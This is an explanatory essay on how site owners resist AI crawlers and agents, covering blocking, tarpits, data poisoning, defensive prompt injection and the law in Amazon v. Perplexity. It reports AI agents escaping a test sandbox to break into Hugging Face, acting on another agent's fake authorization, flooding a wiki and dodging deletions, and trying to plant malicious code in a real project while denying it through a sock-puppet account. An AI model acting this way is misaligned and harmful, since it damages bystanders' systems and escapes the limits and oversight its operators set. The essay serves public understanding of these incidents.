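# When third parties may lawfully and ethically sabotage autonomous AI agents

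## AI crawlers, AI agents and self-help: the background

Self-help means acting to protect one's own interests without a court or the police. People who run websites, publish art or maintain software now practise it against uninvited AI systems. They block the systems, trap them in endless pages, publish material meant to corrupt models trained on it, and plant text meant to stop or divert the systems. Much of this is as ordinary as locking a door, but some of it takes effect inside other people's computers, where both the law and the ethics are difficult.

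### Who is involved

An AI crawler is a program that copies web pages in bulk, either to train an AI model or to supply it with facts. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, run crawlers that gather training text. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent that carries out a task for an ordinary person or firm is a user-directed agent. A briefing for the Austrian Parliament lists booking a hotel or flight, filling in a form and ordering goods as examples of such tasks. An attacking agent is one that is breaking into or damaging someone's system, whether or not a person told it to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 were attacking agents even though no human had sent them there.

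An AI agent's developer builds the model, its user sets the agent to work, and a defender is a third party who acts against it. When Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent belonging to a man named Jacobs, he was the user and the editors were the defenders. Gizmodo reported that Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to stop the agent with a "killswitch" and to find out who ran it. He also conceded that he "might have suggested" the agent's later complaint about its treatment. A defender often cannot tell from outside how much of an agent's conduct a person asked for.

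An agent works in a loop. A language model reads text that holds its task and whatever it has gathered so far, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as opening a page or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the text again. The user's request, the contents of a web page and a note from another program all reach the model as text. The model can mistake one for another, so the words on a page can change what the agent does next.

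OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of the July breach, describes an agent that at first held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted the word GO on a shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although the agent that posted it had no authority to approve anything. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, so text steers agents only some of the time.

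Whatever an agent does after reading such text, it does with the access it already has, usually from its user. That access can be extensive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent with a login to its user's machine that altered the system until the computer was unusable, although the damage was unintended.

### What defenders complain of

The oldest complaint about AI crawlers is the load they put on websites. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that in 2024 OpenAI's training crawler requested pages from one website more than 3 million times in a single day, and that Anthropic's crawler hit iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides, more than a million times in a day. The 3 million figure is a poor measure of harm because the site was a joke, made of billions of near-empty pages linked to one another. It mainly shows that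 the crawler could not recognise a worthless site. The iFixit figure is a better guide to what a real business faces. A million requests a day is about twelve every second.

Sites differ in how well they can handle bot traffic. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), Wikipedia copes easily with short rushes of readers, but the constant mass of bot requests is a structural problem that drains resources from volunteers and readers. Small operators have fewer choices. On the Linux news site LWN, a reader posting as malmedal suggested in *Honeypots* (2025) diverting bots to a cheap spare server and keeping them busy there. Another participant, who was fighting the same traffic, replied that the spare server costs money too. That operator saw only two options, buying more capacity or risking the exclusion of real readers, and had chosen the second.

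A site can refuse crawlers by publishing a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that may fetch its pages and the pages they may fetch, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. 404 Media found that companies run several crawlers under names that often change, and that some companies ignore the file or find ways around it. The typical user of the harsher defences is a site owner who has refused a crawler and sees in the server logs that it keeps coming back.

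A third grievance is that AI companies take the material and give nothing back. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has a mild version of this complaint, since anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text. It sells large commercial users an interface that makes reuse easier, and a Wikimedia slide presentation asks companies for attribution that will "help bring users back". Artists and publishers who never agreed to any reuse have a stronger objection, which is to the copying itself.

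### Direct damage: three incidents of 2026

Until recently, defenders mostly faced bills and lost readers. In 2026, agents began to damage other people's systems directly, and three incidents from that year show how much the victims' situations can differ.

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed research questions, and later agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so they could use answers left on the wiki.

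Press accounts disagree about the scale. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, gave a range of 15,000 to 18,000 edits to DseWiki. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explained that most of the difference comes from what was counted, since the researchers' 18,000 covers six wikis, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits for DseWiki alone. The researchers' published data contain 13,403 edits for DseWiki. By any of these counts, the agents overwhelmed the wiki, creating some 4,584 pages, compared with the 2,640 that people had written there since 2001.

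According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator first cleaned up the wiki on 2 June. Two weeks later, it received about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at best around 100 a day, while 400 new ones appeared daily, and someone had to restore the front page nine times. On 19 June, an agent posted a notice that pages seemed to be getting deleted in alphabetical order and gave the address of a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

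Activity stopped on 22 June, and the moderator does not seem to have been the cause. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site just before. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that the company had found its agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story on 4 September. On the same day Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki from Graz in Austria, put editing behind a password. He could have done so in June, and it would probably have worked, but the password ended 25 years of open editing.

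Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 websites besides DseWiki. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believed OpenAI ran had made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and generated traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). It is unsettled whether such conduct by agents breaks the law, and OpenAI disputes that the wiki episode was hacking.

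The Hugging Face incident was more than a nuisance. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and searched other companies' computers for the answers to their test. They ran roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They obtained internal datasets and service credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

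Hugging Face had a professional security team, which used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The attack ended after the team cut network access. The team did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July, a week after the last action, so the team had no developer to contact during the attack. Hitting back at the source would also have been unsafe. OpenAI says that on 9 July one agent took control of part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, which gave it a base for later attacks. A counterstrike against that base would have hit a bystander, meaning a person or system harmed by a defence aimed at someone else.

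The last case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one of its exercises, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to work its way through a simulated company network. It searched the open internet for related material and settled on a real software project whose name happened to match a keyword in the exercise. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent then spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted there. An onlooker read the proposed change and publicly warned that it was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second account to vouch for itself, but the maintainer stopped the attempt by closing the request.

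The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs, and found no resulting harm. A single agent took most of the actions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattack and deliberately left internet access on, so the count doesn't show how often the publicly available versions would act this way. The incidents do show that a maintainer with no connection to an AI test can become its target.

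All three victims could see that something was wrong, but others could not. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during its own tests, and that two of the three had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Owners cannot respond to an intruder they never notice, which is much of the appeal of defences that run unattended on a system. But these defences also go off without anyone first checking who triggered them.

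### Four defences, ordered by reach

One useful way to sort the defences is by how far from the defender's own equipment they take effect.

Refusing access is the least intrusive measure because it changes nothing on the agent's or crawler's side. The defender posts a robots.txt file, blocks an address, requires a password or, like the maintainer in the British test, rejects a contribution.

The next step is to waste the crawler's time with a tarpit, a set of generated pages that link endlessly to one another, so that a crawler following the links never finishes. The best-known tarpit program is Nepenthes. According to 404 Media, its pseudonymous author says it can be used "defensively", to bury a site's real pages among false ones, or "offensively", to waste the AI company's computing power as an end in itself. A tarpit uses the operator's resources only while the crawler keeps requesting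 pages.

Data poisoning means publishing altered or false material so that a model trained on it works worse. The defender changes only their own files, but any harm appears later in a model on the developer's computers, and may affect people who use that model and have never heard of the defender.

Giving the agent instructions works fastest and has the widest reach. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it and written so that the system treats it as an instruction. When a defender uses it against an unwanted agent, it is called defensive prompt injection. An instruction to stop may only end the agent's visit, but an instruction to delete files takes effect wherever the agent has access, which may include the laptop of a programmer who was only using it for help. The programming library jqwik carried hidden text aimed at coding agents of this kind.

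Refusals and tarpits take effect mainly on the defender's own system, while poisoned data and planted instructions take effect mainly on somebody else's. That difference matters a good deal to the legal argument but does not settle it. Hack-back is a victim's action against an attacker that takes effect on computers the victim does not own, and lawyers usually picture the victim breaking into the attacker's machine. Someone who plants an instruction does not break into anything, because the agent comes to the page, reads the text and acts on it elsewhere. Courts in older hacking cases seldom had to decide whether such a defender has done something to the other computer or has only written words on their own website.

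Reach is also a poor measure of harm. The operator on LWN who knowingly risked shutting out real readers used the mildest type of defence and may still have harmed innocent people, whereas a planted instruction that makes an attacking agent give up might hurt nobody.

Any of these defences can therefore be judged on both whether it is lawful and whether it is justified. Suppose the agents in July had stored Hugging Face's private data in the Modal customer's application, and Hugging Face's engineers had gone in and deleted the copy. The main United States anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids entering a computer without authorization (permission from someone entitled to give it) and taking information from it or deliberately damaging it. The engineers would have had no such permission, so they would probably have broken the law. But it is hard to say they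 would have done wrong if the data was about to spread, nobody could reach the customer in time, and the deletion affected nothing else.

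## Refusing access: robots.txt, blocking and the courts

Turning an agent away carries little legal risk for the defender, and the difficulties are mostly practical. Weak methods of refusal work only if the visitor cooperates, while strong ones involve guessing which visitors are machines, sometimes wrongly. The courts matter because a defender who does more than refuse, for instance by setting a tarpit, usually argues that the agent had no right to be there, which is often less clear than it sounds.

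### Asking: robots.txt and terms of service

Martijn Koster, a web developer, proposed robots.txt in 1994 as a "notice to robots". Zyte's *robots.txt overview* likens the file to a sign on a gate and reports that 75.8% of 11,100 popular landing pages now have one. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has some interest in the file not blocking access. Each crawler looks up its own name in the file and applies the rules to itself, so the site makes no decision during the visit. An owner who lists crawlers by name has to update the file when those names change.

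Terms of service put the refusal into a contract, in ordinary prose. They can forbid all automated copying without naming any crawler, but they don't block access, and any enforcement has to come later from a court.

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person has asked an agent to fetch a page. OpenAI removed its promise to comply for such fetches in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. Google's documentation has stated since March 2026 that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person requested the page. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. Google has a point, since ordinary browsers have never checked robots.txt, but a browser brings the site a reader, while an agent may fetch twenty pages and show its user none of them.

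### How often agents obey

The best measurement so far is *ScrapeBench*, by Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026). They collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 heavily visited websites and found that 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping in at least one of them. They then gave six AI models a tool for fetching pages and told each to scrape every site's landing page. They counted a violation whenever a model fetched any content from a site that prohibited scraping. They varied the request from a bare instruction to a stern legal warning, and in one version told the model to ignore the rules. They also asked 180 people to decide, for each site, whether to press a button that would scrape it.

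The table gives the share of prohibiting sites that each model, or the human participants, left alone.

| | Bare request | Links to the rules supplied | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
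| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Most users will type something like the bare request, so the first column is the one that matters to a site owner. The paper's abstract describes human compliance as comparable to the agents', which is hard to reconcile with that column. But people refused almost indiscriminately. On the bare request, they declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no prohibition, only ten percentage points less than for the sites that had one. With the rules pasted in and no warning, Claude declined to scrape 83.6% of the sites that prohibited it and wrongly refused only 8.2% of the others, so it distinguished between them much better than people did. Its near-perfect score in the last column is less impressive, because it also refused 98.5% of the sites that allowed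 scraping. The instruction to ignore the terms seems to have triggered a blanket refusal.

Fetching the rules did little to stop the scraping. When the prompt supplied links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, but it still scraped about six in seven of the sites that prohibited it. Agents gave a reason for 42.5% of the violations sampled. In about 70% of those cases, the reason was that robots.txt allowed the visit, and the agent then disregarded the terms. Website practices help explain this, since 1,024 of the 1,626 sites that prohibited scraping (63%) did so only in their terms. An agent that obeyed robots.txt but read nothing else would have missed the prohibition on those sites.

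The figures have several limitations. Fetching one landing page barely burdens a site, and a commercial agent may have controls that a bare model with a fetching tool lacks. Imperial and colleagues also seem to have counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if it named any AI crawler, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, even when they were testing a different agent. This can affect at most the 101 sites that prohibited scraping in robots.txt alone. The models' makers had also released newer ones by the time the paper appeared. Still, the paper is probably right in its main finding that a request alone will not keep out an agent whose user has said nothing about rules.

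### Enforcing: filters, puzzles, networks, logins and signatures

The simplest barrier is a filter on the server that refuses any request with a listed network address or user-agent string. The user-agent string is a short text, sent with most requests, that identifies the visiting software. It is easy to fake, so a crawler can pass as an ordinary browser, and a malicious bot can use the name of a respectable one, which then gets blamed. Addresses are harder to fake, but many people may share one through a mobile carrier, a university or a privacy service. An owner who blocks a data centre's whole address range to stop one crawler also blocks every archive and research project that rents machines there.

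Websites can use puzzles to screen visitors without identifying them. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes the visitor's browser do a small computation before the page loads. The browser has to find a number which, combined with some text from the site and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with *k* binary zeros. It can only find this number by trial and error, which takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average. The server checks the answer with a single calculation, which confirms only that the visitor did the work.

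The puzzles require computing that one reader will hardly notice but a crawler must repeat again and again. If each puzzle takes one second, a crawler making a million requests a day, as Anthropic's did at iFixit, and solving a fresh puzzle each time would keep about twelve processor cores busy. That would deter a careless hobbyist, but a company training large models could easily afford it. In August 2025 Codeberg, a nonprofit code-hosting service in Germany, reported that crawlers had begun solving its Anubis puzzles. Meanwhile, an old phone may need many seconds to solve a puzzle that takes a server one.

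Hosting networks such as Cloudflare have much more evidence for identifying crawlers than a single site has. Cloudflare relays traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, so it can watch the same visitor across thousands of them and recognise a crawler by its behaviour, whatever name it gives. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. Blocking by a network is probably the most effective barrier a small operator can get without giving up open access. But a misidentified visitor may lose access to many unrelated sites at once, with no one obvious to complain to.

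A login wall lets the site grant access by account and hides its content from anyone without one. DseWiki's milder version requires a password to edit. Logins work poorly against user-directed agents, which log in with the customer's own account and so look like the customer.

Signed identities are meant to prevent impersonation. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request with the matching secret key, and the site verifies the signature. To impersonate the agent, someone would have to steal the secret key. OpenAI has used such signatures for its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare checks them. A valid signature identifies the agent's operator but doesn't show what the agent will do once inside, and only operators who want to be recognized will sign. If sites start refusing all unsigned requests, small developers will need a way to get on the approved list,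 and large companies may end up running that list.

### People and institutions shut out by mistake

Someone with an old browser, or with scripts turned off for security, may never get past a puzzle like Anubis because the browser can't run it. Filters that look for human-like mouse movement can misjudge a person who navigates by keyboard, voice or screen reader. Operators have little idea how often this happens. A server log records a failed challenge but not whether a person was behind it, and someone who can't open a site can't easily use its contact form.

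Archives have a different problem because they really do copy pages automatically. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, after finding that AI companies were collecting Reddit posts from it. The archive had done nothing wrong, but it gave those companies a way around Reddit's own restrictions. Blocks aimed at AI can also affect search engines. In 2025 Google used one crawler for both its search index and the AI summaries above the results, so a site owner who blocked it to avoid the summaries would also have disappeared from search.

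When Imperial and colleagues built their dataset, about 30% of the sites had protection, such as Cloudflare's, that stopped their program from retrieving even the terms of service, so they had to open those sites by hand. An agent that tried to read the rules first would presumably have been blocked too.

Legal restrictions can do similar damage. In the Amazon case below, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief that journalists and researchers also use scrapers and browser extensions, often with access that volunteers give them to their own accounts. A broad reading of the anti-hacking laws would threaten those projects. It would also harm disabled shoppers who use an unwanted agent as assistive software because telling it what to buy is easier than working through a cluttered page.

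### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither. Amazon also alleges in its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it.

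Amazon (2025) followed with a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. It raised the serious security concern that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't let shoppers add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied, according to Mondaq, that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling, and both accounts may well be right.

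Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending, though she thought the question was close. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, and according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), it never took effect.

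Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks, and with users' permission it sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The court held that the users' permission was sufficient at first, but that after the letter Power was accessing Facebook's computers without authorization. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which may eject him despite the friend's permission.

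A company that ignores a letter and gets around a block closely resembles Power, so the March ruling was unsurprising. At the appeal hearing in June, the judges were unsure which analogy to use. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the panel unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information, and a civil claim of this kind requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The panel read "whoever" as a person or company, and "accesses" as "enters". It then looked at how Comet works, drawing on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's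 AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process. The browser runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The panel concluded from this that the customer had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It reasoned that the Assistant could not be the intruder because, "however advanced", it was "a tool, not a person". The California law is broader, since it covers anyone who causes access, but the panel thought that this still meant the customer. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had acted on Facebook and the earlier court had assumed that this was access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds a third case, in which a browser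 extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and a court declined to call that access. Comet's Assistant did more than the extension, but its maker's servers had no more direct contact with the website's.

The panel also worried about criminal law, because the CFAA defines access the same way in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's access was unauthorised, its customers might be guilty of helping it. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, since part of it was that the Assistant might not find a shopper the best price.

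The reasoning is weak where it emphasizes which machine connected to which. An intruder who works through a hijacked computer never connects directly to the victim either, yet nobody would say that the computer's owner broke in. Comet is different because a customer with a valid account installed it and told it to go shopping. If that is the better reason, an agent that does something its user never asked for falls outside the ruling, even when it runs on the user's own laptop.

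The opinion leaves this and much else open. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote, and it considered only the meaning of access on the facts before it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a more autonomous agent, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, could still lead to liability. Many agents run in their developer's data centre. The decision also concerned only Amazon's likelihood of success, so the case continues.

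On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and cites server evidence. If the dispute turns out to be about how Comet connects to Amazon, it will concern the fact on which the ruling rests.

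Amazon had meanwhile gone back to simply refusing access, and on 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. The August ruling does not prevent this, because Amazon may have no hacking claim against an agent's maker and still be free to block the agent.

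### When nobody told the agent to break in

Unlike Perplexity, OpenAI had no customer to point to when its test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents, set the task and supplied the computers, so if the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's.

The harder element is intent. The CFAA punishes *intentional* access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to enter Hugging Face. The company believed, perhaps carelessly, that the test environment would contain the agents. Carelessness about the entry is not enough under the statute. A prosecutor could try to show that someone noticed the intrusion and let it continue, or that OpenAI intended whatever followed when it told agents to attack anything between them and an answer. The second theory seems a stretch. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If it doesn't, and its developer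 had none either, then it's possible that no one committed a crime, even though a human who carried out the same break-in might go to prison.

DseWiki's position under the CFAA is weaker still. Anyone could edit the wiki, so it is hard to call the agents' access unauthorized, at least before the moderator started deleting their pages. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* in 2022 that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorization, and similar reasoning may apply to a wiki with no password.

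Negligence is the more promising route for a victim, since it requires only that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that harm resulted. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove carelessness and a recoverable loss, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, which might include the hours Hugging Face's engineers spent on the clean-up. The UK AI Security Institute left internet access on during its test, which makes carelessness easier to argue, but if no harm resulted there may be nothing to claim.

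None of this helps during an attack, when the victim may not know whose agents are involved. At the time, Hugging Face's engineers could see that something had entered without permission and was taking data. That seems enough to justify shutting it out, as people do with stray animals, even if a court later finds that nobody broke the law.

### Contract, trespass and circumvention

Amazon's notice to Muse users relied on contract, and the appeals court had expressly left contract claims open. Such claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. HiQ won its argument about public data but later lost the case, because the trial court found that its scraping and fake profiles breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

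The difficulty with a contract claim is finding someone who agreed to the terms. With Comet, it was Amazon's customers who accepted the Conditions of Use, and a shop that sues its customers for shopping will lose them. Amazon might do better by arguing that Perplexity induced them to break their agreements. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists that kind of claim among those the court did not reach. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that ordinary people could face legal liability because they didn't check every site's terms before sending an agent there. He also concedes that Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear and that it is fair to ask why the law shouldn't back them.

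Someone who runs a crawler that reads public pages without an account may not have agreed to the site's terms. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Another judge of the same court dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, partly because X was using contract law to control copying that federal copyright law already governs.

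Trespass to chattels, the old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, doesn't require an agreement between the parties, but it generally requires actual harm to the computer or its operation. A server operator has a decent argument if crawler traffic crashes the server, but hardly any if they merely dislike the visits.

American law separately forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025, a federal court in New York ruled in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that robots.txt is not such a measure, since it is only a request. A login wall is much more likely to qualify. Puzzles are a harder case, because a crawler that solves an Anubis puzzle has arguably done exactly what the site required.

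### Copyright and the European opt-out

In the United States, a refusal has little direct effect on whether copying infringes copyright. Copying a protected work requires permission unless it is fair use, which depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, a federal judge held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated ones was not. The judge's reasoning did not rely on any writer's notice saying "do not train on this".

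European Union law can give the notice legal effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. If the reservation is valid, a company needs a licence or another exception to copy the work for commercial training. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. Many researchers and archives can therefore copy works lawfully despite a reservation, although the exception does not remove technical barriers such as a Cloudflare block.

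The EU's AI Act builds on the directive by requiring companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to following robots.txt. The file can therefore determine whether copying is lawful in the EU, though in some other places following it is only a courtesy. It is less clear how far the EU rules apply to copying done on servers outside Europe.

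Much then depends on what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had compiled a dataset of image links for AI training, for downloading one of his pictures from a site whose terms, in plain English, prohibited automated access. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that plain English might be enough, since software could by then understand it, although it decided for LAION under the research exception. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, and found that the terms had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

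That reasoning will be harder to apply to copying done now. In the *ScrapeBench* tests, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were given each site's terms, and each model declined to scrape more than 70% of the sites that prohibited it. They could hardly have done so without understanding the text, so their developers would have trouble arguing in a European court that machines cannot read such terms. The 1,024 sites in the study that stated their refusal only in prose have the most to gain if courts accept that machines can read it.

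## Tarpits: traps that waste a crawler's time

A tarpit lets a crawler in and serves it an endless supply of worthless pages. It is an odd defence, because the site keeps serving an unwanted visitor at the owner's expense. Some owners choose it out of anger, and others because blocked crawlers tend to return under a different identity.

### How the trap works

A simple crawler keeps a list of addresses to visit. It downloads the page at the first address, adds any new links to the list and moves on to the next. On an ordinary site, the links soon repeat and the list runs out. A tarpit generates each page only when a crawler requests it and fills the page with links to more pages of the same kind, so the list grows faster than the crawler can visit the addresses.

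*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running a crawler on a local copy of the tarpit program Iocaine and on a fixed website with similar pages. The crawl of the fixed site ended after 395 requests. In the tarpit, each request used one address and revealed an average of 4.37 new ones. When the researchers stopped at their limit of 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses remained unvisited. The crawl would have ended only if the crawler had a built-in limit.

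Some tarpits also answer slowly, which delays the crawler and reduces the load on the server. Many fill their pages with nonsense text that can read like English for half a sentence. They generate it with a Markov chain, a program that counts which words follow which in a source text and then picks each next word at random according to those counts.

Both the maze and the slow answer come from the fight against spam. In the 1990s spammers sent programs across the web to collect email addresses, and some site owners responded with Ronald F. Guilmette's wpoison, which generated endless linked pages of bogus content. Readers of the technology sites Hackaday and OSnews recognised the new traps as its descendants. Other anti-spam programs answered suspected spammers very slowly. Hopkins (2013), in *http-tarpit*, applied that idea to the web by sending one byte every few seconds, to tie up the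 limited number of connections an attacker could hold open. One OSnews reader said tarpits hadn't worked against email spam, but gave no figures.

### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

Nepenthes, released in January 2025 by a pseudonymous developer called Aaron B, traps crawlers in a maze of web pages. A site owner puts the maze somewhere on the site and links to it. The program traps any crawler that follows the link, including search engine crawlers as well as AI crawlers. Aaron B told 404 Media that the pages had received millions of hits from bots, including Google's.

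Iocaine, by the Hungarian developer Gergely Nagy, appeared the same month. It works with a site's reverse proxy, the server that receives requests first, to send the maze to visitors it judges to be unwelcome bots and the real page to everyone else. According to the documentation for version 1.0.0, iocaine leaves any slowing down to the proxy. Nagy told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he considers it a bug if a human visitor ever sees the maze.

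He had tried returning error pages, but many crawlers then came back in greater numbers and better disguised. Crawlers that received plausible pages behaved somewhat better. Crawlers that openly identify themselves, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, didn't react to errors this way, so the argument for trapping them rather than blocking them is weaker.

Cloudflare, the hosting network, gave a similar reason for launching its own version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), a block alerts the scraper's operator, who then changes approach. Customers, including those with free accounts, can turn on the labyrinth, which adds hidden links to the pages Cloudflare sends to suspected scrapers. The links lead to pages that Cloudflare has generated in advance with AI, about scientific facts unrelated to the site.

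A visitor who goes four links deep is very likely a machine, and Cloudflare uses that evidence to recognise the same crawler on other customers' sites. A lone site owner can't do this at nearly the same scale. The announcement gave no figures for how many crawlers the labyrinth caught or how much of their time it wasted. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, shows that the service is still available.

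### A billion requests for a fake company

Dan Silvers ran the largest published experiment and presented it in July 2026 to the internet measurement group at IETF 126, a meeting in Vienna of the body that sets internet standards. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website he built for a fictitious company. The site had a valid robots.txt file, simple pages full of text and tens of billions of possible addresses. Silvers did nothing to slow or block AI crawlers, and the server returned each page in about ten milliseconds, so the experiment tested an endless site without slow responses.

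In five months the site served a billion requests for 969 million different addresses, so the crawlers rarely fetched the same page twice. The table shows some of the busiest crawlers.

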